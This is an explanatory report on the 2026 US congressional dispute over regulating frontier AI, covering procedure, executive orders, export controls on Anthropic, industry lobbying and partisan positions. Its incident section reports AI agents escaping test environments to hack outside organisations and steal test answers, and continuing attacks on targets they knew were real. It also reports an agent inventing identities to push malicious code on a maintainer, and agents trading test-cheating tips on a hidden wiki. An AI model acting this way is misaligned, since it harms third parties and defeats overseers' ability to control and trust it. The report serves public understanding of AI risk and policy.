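# The division in Congress over regulating AI risk, fall 2026

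## How an AI bill becomes law, and what rules existed by September 2026

In the fall of 2026, the United States Congress was divided over whether and how to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In September, people inside the AI industry publicly warned about where the technology was heading, and lawmakers came under pressure to respond. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota, negotiated with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, over an AI safety bill whose text they did not publish (the "Senate draft" from here on). Other members offered rival bills. Lawmakers also fought over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because some states had already passed AI laws.

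Much of the dispute depended on procedure. A bill can have majority support in both chambers and still fail, and any AI bill that had not become law by early January 2027 would expire automatically.

### The path of a bill

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee that handles its subject, and most bills get no further. The main Senate committee for AI is the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Cruz chaired. The chair chooses which bills receive a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Cruz told Politico in June 2026 that a planned AI markup was "designed to move legislation that has a real chance of passing into law" (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). The committee's senior Democrat, Maria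 Cantwell of Washington, could propose amendments and bargain for her party but could not put a bill on the agenda.

A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, and in the Senate the majority leader, Thune, largely decides what comes up. The quick route is unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. The slow route is cloture, the vote to end debate, which takes 60 of the 100 senators, though final passage needs only a simple majority. The cloture vote normally comes on the second day of session after the leader files for it, and if it succeeds, senators can debate for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, so a contested bill can easily take a week of the Senate's time.

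Before the November election, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47, counting two independents who sit with the Democrats. Even a united Republican party therefore needed seven more votes to reach the 60 required for cloture, the vote to end debate. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule through a procedure called reconciliation, but it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so safety duties for AI companies would be hard to pass this way.

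In the House, a simple majority can both bring a bill up and pass it, with no equivalent of cloture. This gives the majority's leaders a great deal of control. The Speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, could keep a bill off the floor even if most members favored it, unless 218 of them signed a petition to force a vote. Republicans had won 220 seats to the Democrats' 215 in 2024, and the margin stayed narrow through later vacancies and special elections. The minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, had no say over the schedule, but he led the Democrats whose votes Johnson would need whenever a few Republicans voted against their party or Johnson used the House's fast-track procedure, which requires a two-thirds vote.

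Both chambers must then pass identical text, and technology bills had repeatedly failed at this step. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it died in the House, Duball notes. In June 2026 the House passed its own children's online safety package. Senators did not support it, largely because it lacked a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, still showed that bill as passed only by the Senate.

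If both chambers agree, the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The threat of a veto was a hurdle for a safety bill because President Donald Trump had built his AI policy on removing rules.

A Congress lasts two years, and the one elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress. As of July 21, Duball counted 33 remaining working days in 2026 when both the House and Senate would be in session. Some of those fell in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, when defeated and retiring members still vote and the old majorities still hold. With so little time, sponsors look for a "vehicle", a bill to which they can attach their policy and that can pass both chambers and reach the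 president. The annual defense authorization act is a favorite because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

### What the bills set out to regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and the company that builds it is a frontier developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an example in the summer of 2026. Because the most capable models keep changing, legislators have looked for something they can measure. State laws on frontier AI and a House draft from June 2026 cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This threshold is easy to check, but it is only a stand-in for danger because it measures how much computing went into a model and does not directly measure what the model can do.

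Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a mass scale. The standard example is a model that guides someone through making and releasing a deadly virus. Each bill sets its own threshold, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that all the US bills set high ones, at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. European Union rules also count violations of rights and environmental harm. The American definitions would not cover a biased hiring system, however many people it wronged.

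Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization's computers, as Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Nobody had told it to. The harm was far below any catastrophic threshold, which shows that a loss of control is not always a catastrophe. A catastrophe can also happen without a loss of control, when a model does exactly what a malicious user asks.

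### The rules already in place

No federal statute dealt with frontier models. *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Brooks Pierce, found no comprehensive federal AI law as of June 9, and the only enacted measure on Steptoe's August list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act does not address catastrophic risk. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after being notified.

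States had gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers, according to a survey of state laws by Center Forward (2026), a policy group. New York also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. Both laws mostly require disclosure. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed and the moderate ones became law.

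Federal testing of AI models before release was voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of about 30 people in the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the agreements would conflict with an order Trump was about to sign.

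Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose these partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

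The order covers a model only if its cyber capabilities qualify, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology but mediocre hacking skills would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the voluntary scheme could also miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find them. Trump could not simply have made the scheme compulsory. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a licensing requirement would need authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress, and the order invokes no existing statute.

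### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later the government did compel a company. In April Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for public release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. By June the company was offering Mythos 5, with restricted access, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

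The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced it to another US company, which had told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter included no technical case against which to check its account. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that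 no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

Lutnick could act this fast because he used an "is informed" letter. An agency that wants a new rule must ordinarily publish a proposal and take comments. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a license, and the requirement takes effect immediately, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

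It is doubtful that the law stretched that far. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The government's best argument is that access may leak the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the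 United States as an export. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, to justify a rule that applied to all foreigners.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what legal authority and what criteria the department had used, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued five days later. On June 26 Lutnick restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 the department lifted all the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments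 or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Licensing in practice?

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can release a product. The June order states that it does not create such a requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis published by Lawfare in October, calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

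The argument is that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps work together: the administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who may have it early, and has shown that it can force a model off the market. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that a request means something different once the other party has seen what may happen to a company that displeases the government. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, so outsiders could not check how voluntary it was.

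Trump's opponents were not the only ones to make this complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name. Still, the evidence comes from two companies in a single month. OpenAI called its limited launch a "short-term step", and no developer is known to have refused a request, so it is unclear what would happen if one did. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the Anthropic letter, in which Commerce was reacting to the hacking abilities of two particular models rather than claiming power over AI models in general. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how those releases went, but the public record does not establish that it is a settled system.

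Conner would keep the power, and proposes that Congress let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the day it shut its models down. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which only Congress could create.

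## The warnings that put Congress under pressure

Anthropic and other AI companies were asking for federal rules. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than governments could respond. He released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models with the essay. Amodei expected biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" to follow the hacking risks that Mythos had raised, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own framework. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now wanted third parties to test AI systems and help develop standards, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted an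 international forum like the UN's nuclear watchdog that would use access to models and markets as leverage, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

The leading companies favored some regulation before the events that alarmed Congress. They asked for it more urgently after their own models broke into other people's computers.

### The summer's incidents

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before, after its security team detected and stopped it. OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test.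 According to Semafor, Altman told a podcast that it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the case on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

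OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later counted four incidents, and a scan of its transcripts found no others as severe.

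Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Fixing the internet connection alone would not remove either tendency.

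On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on a hacking test it had run 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the companies' filters. It could not say how likely such behavior would be elsewhere, or how far the agents had treated the real world as part of the exercise.

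The last disclosure of the summer was the most awkward for OpenAI because outsiders made it. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the agents had used the wiki for about two months to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

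No US law required OpenAI to report the wiki case, Nolan found, even though California and New York had by then passed laws on frontier models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for such disclosures, but Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, argued that legislators should extend the existing transparency laws instead.

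In these cases, agents from two leading developers attacked real targets without permission. All the known break-ins happened during hacking tests with safeguards reduced, so they are weak evidence of how often a publicly available model would do the same. After the July disclosures but before the British one, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that two companies' reports did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

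### The petition and the resignation

On July 28, between the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives also signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow this down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

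Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). He also called on other employees to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

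According to Huamani, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that others had said much the same before. This time, however, people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing advanced models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios published all three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). It called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members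 of Congress to take them seriously.

Coxon's most quoted line was that people in the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger and Marks are good evidence that some of them do. Their belief is a forecast, though, and no incident of the summer comes close to testing it. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, and even on that estimate humanity is much more likely than not to survive the decade. A risk of that size would still be far above anything regulators accept from other industries.

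### What the company heads asked for in September

OpenAI responded the day after the resignation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements that were "capability-based", so that a company's duties would depend on what its model can do. The state laws instead use a test based on how much computing went into training. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would continue to support state legislation until Congress acted. He also wanted common standards among the leading labs, and global ones "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices the same day to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

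On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay that called on AI developers to increase their models' abilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said within hours that they agreed, as eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported. The essay went further than the July petition by asking for an actual slowdown. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and it is easy to agree in public. Three days before the essay, Axios had observed that the companies were still going "full speed ahead" while pleading for regulation.

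The whole industry did not agree either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised that the debate was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described his position as its own safety argument, in which wide access protects people from a future run by a few companies and governments.

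### How the alarm reached lawmakers

Congress returned from recess on September 14, with four legislative days left before House members went home to campaign. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators, while Trump and Johnson resisted calls for emergency regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had arranged a private briefing for colleagues from both parties. The planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face hack.

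Some members were already looking into the incidents. After the Hugging Face hack, Democratic representatives Pat Ryan of New York and Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. After the wiki story broke, Ryan said the company had refused to answer, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the hack and gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions. LaCasse notes that sources with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's work on the Senate draft. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

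Voters were uneasy as well. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported these figures in December without the exact question, the sample size or the interview dates, so they cannot show whether Coxon's warning changed anyone's mind. Nearly everyone can support "guardrails," which could mean anything from a voluntary test to a ban. The 91 percent is therefore better evidence that voters wanted something done than that they favored any particular bill.

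### Campaign money for and against regulation

By June 22, well before the warnings reached Congress, super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, which cites the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

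Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future had raised over $75 million and spent $23.5 million. Most of its money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants AI standards set nationally and opposes policies it believes would stifle innovation or help China. The rival Public First network had spent $16.6 million, and Anthropic had announced a $20 million contribution to a nonprofit connected with it. That nonprofit opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards to replace them.

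The two sides fought over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had once worked for the data company Palantir, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring congressman, in a district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the seat. Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors began spending heavily to stop him. They claimed in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Groups backed by Anthropic responded by spending millions to support Bores, and a super PAC founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent almost $2 million more.

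By the eve of the June 23 vote, the groups linked to the two AI companies had spent more than $15 million on the contest, about a third of what AI super PACs had spent on all congressional races. The attacks seemed mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, so it is far from clear that the donors got what they wanted. But Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, thought the spending was aimed mainly at other politicians. She argued that one new congressman would have little influence over federal AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten candidates elsewhere.

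OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce money's influence in politics. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

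### The sceptics' reply

This spending gave sceptics a reason to distrust the warnings. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to raise their valuations, and inviting regulation that would suit them as the dominant firms. Both companies were preparing to go public. When the July petition appeared, critics also accused the signatories of naivety about China and asked why the industry wanted Washington to halt work that the companies could halt themselves. The AI Daily Brief found merit in all of these criticisms in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

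The incidents are hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Hugging Face detected the July hack itself, a British government institute reported the August case, and outside researchers exposed the wiki, which a company looking for attention would hardly have kept quiet about, as OpenAI did. The predictions are much easier to doubt, because a forecast of extinction cannot be checked against victims or log files. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was sure, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away. This is only one anecdote, recalled from memory, but it is a fair reason not to treat an insider's confidence as proof. Insiders do see unreleased models that nobody else can examine, so their fears carry some weight even when their timelines are unreliable.

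The charge that the companies want rules to keep out competitors is harder to settle. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a version of it in August when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driver's licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies. His answer is reasonable, since a rule that applies only to the largest models would spare most start-ups, but such a rule could still hinder a newcomer trying to build one of those models.

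The companies halted some of the work themselves. OpenAI shelved its unreleased model, and Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Anthropic argues that the government should be involved because slowing the whole field takes coordination that others can verify.

In December, Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, wrote that technology executives draft the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. He doubted that Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". The campaign filings support his claim about funding, but they fit less well with the idea of an industry buying one agreed law, since OpenAI's backers and Anthropic spent millions against each other in Manhattan.

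## Whether Congress should act at all: the positions of leaders and factions

The companies had asked for federal rules, but many lawmakers doubted that the country needed any. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026), published in Time on September 25, reported that lawmakers were finding "little agreement on what action to take". NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), published on September 16, described a more basic disagreement over whether regulating AI was Congress's job.

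Opinions about AI mostly followed party lines. In June NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party leaned the other way. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats left the "critical" group after NOTUS asked members whether the label fit. It also covered attitudes toward AI in general, including data centers and jobs, so it is only a rough guide to how members would vote on a safety bill.

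The parties were closer in 2024, when a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had since "really set things back in Congress".

Almost nobody opposed every federal law on AI. None of the Republicans NOTUS interviewed did, and the House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing sexual images without consent, by 409 votes to 2. NPR found that protecting children was another possible area of agreement. But such laws mostly govern what people do with AI products. In September, the argument was about whether the government should interfere in how companies build their most powerful models, and members of the same party disagreed about that.

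### Johnson's answer

On September 15 Speaker Johnson said that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He agreed that AI should be developed safely but said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." If they wanted to slow down, they should, and they did not need the government to tell them to. He said the country could not have a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

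Johnson argued that companies can manage the risk without a law and that a law halting development would give China the lead. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. The worry about China was common among the Republicans NOTUS surveyed, and some Democrats shared it. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, called AI "a national security issue, and a China issue".

### The argument from China

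The China argument counts against a law only if the United States is ahead, the law would slow American companies down, China would carry on regardless, and losing the lead would be worse than whatever the law would prevent.

"We're leading by a lot," Trump said on September 29 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Two weeks earlier he had argued that any slowdown would waste the advantage (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). A large lead weakens the case against rules, because a country that is far ahead can accept some delay. Both statements could be true if the lead were large but easy to lose, though Trump would need to show why that was so.

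A moratorium would by definition slow American companies. Most of the bipartisan bills before Congress in September had milder requirements, such as tests or published safety plans. These also take time and money, and Vince Fong, a California Republican, told NOTUS that more regulation now would "stifle innovation". But delaying a product by some weeks for a test is very different from losing to China. Johnson was arguing against something much stronger than most of the bills, but Amodei had called for slower development three days before, and Jeffries had endorsed "slowing things down" the previous day.

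The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, told NPR that the Chinese government saw AI as "an existential race to win" and was investing accordingly. Yet during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither the channel nor Xi's call shows that China would accept limits, because the channel doesn't restrict research and a leader can call for cooperation without giving anything up. But Trump was not trying to find out whether China would accept them. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said of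 working with China. Altman, by contrast, had said that international coordination was where the companies would need the government's help.

The United States can also protect its lead in AI by slowing China's progress. In November it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). If such controls work, the lead depends less on sparing American developers from regulation.

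Most of the disagreement is over whether falling behind China or going too fast is more dangerous. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If the warnings are right, a country does not make itself safer by being first to build a system it cannot control. If they are badly exaggerated, as Johnson thought, even a small loss of ground to China may be unacceptable. The China argument therefore cannot refute the warnings, because it depends on their being overstated. It is a serious objection to a moratorium that only the United States observes, but a much weaker one to testing or incident reporting.

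### The argument for self-regulation

Johnson's other claim depends on what companies want, what they can do alone, and what outsiders can see.

Trump defended the AI leaders' motives by saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. OpenAI's recent conduct gives this argument some support. On September 28 the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model". But that same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A developer also suffers only part of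 the harm from an accident. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, told the Associated Press that the public bears the consequences of the unsafe decisions companies make when they race each other.

Johnson says companies should slow down if they want to, which assumes that each can make this choice by itself. But a company gains more by continuing when its rivals stop. Even if all the leading developers preferred a joint slowdown to a race, each might continue because it did not trust the others. A law can solve this problem by binding them all at once. A promise can too, but only if the companies believe that someone will notice when one of them breaks it.

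The summer's events had given them little reason to believe that. OpenAI had acknowledged the wiki episode only after outside researchers exposed it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned against putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

Companies might still behave well without a law. They know their systems better than any agency does, and they made several of the summer's disclosures when no US law required them to. But the argument for relying on them is weakest when caution would make a company fall behind its competitors, which is also when the stakes are highest.

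### Trump: the "hoax" and the powers he already had

Trump went further than Johnson. In a series of posts on September 14, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That may have made it harder for Republicans to treat AI safety as a technical matter on which they could disagree with him.

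He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a fair question with several possible answers. Trump's allies suspected a campaign, and David Sacks, his AI adviser, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The executives may not have thought the rules they wanted would ruin them, or they may have been frightened enough to accept the cost. Their calls for regulation do not show which explanation is right.

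In his September 12 essay, Amodei had worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". The word "hoax" might fit that forecast, but not the summer's break-ins, which had already happened.

Trump also argued, more practically, that he did not need Congress. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, adding that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The June export controls on Anthropic show that he had power in practice, though on doubtful legal grounds. Criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company was guilty of a hack that nobody had told the agents to carry out.

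Trump said the danger was invented but also took credit for containing it, which is somewhat inconsistent. The most generous reading is that he rejected stories about extinction but accepted that AI companies could do ordinary kinds of harm. If so, he and some supporters of legislation were closer than they sounded, since a person can support a bill on hacking or biological weapons without believing in a machine takeover.

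### The accord of September 29

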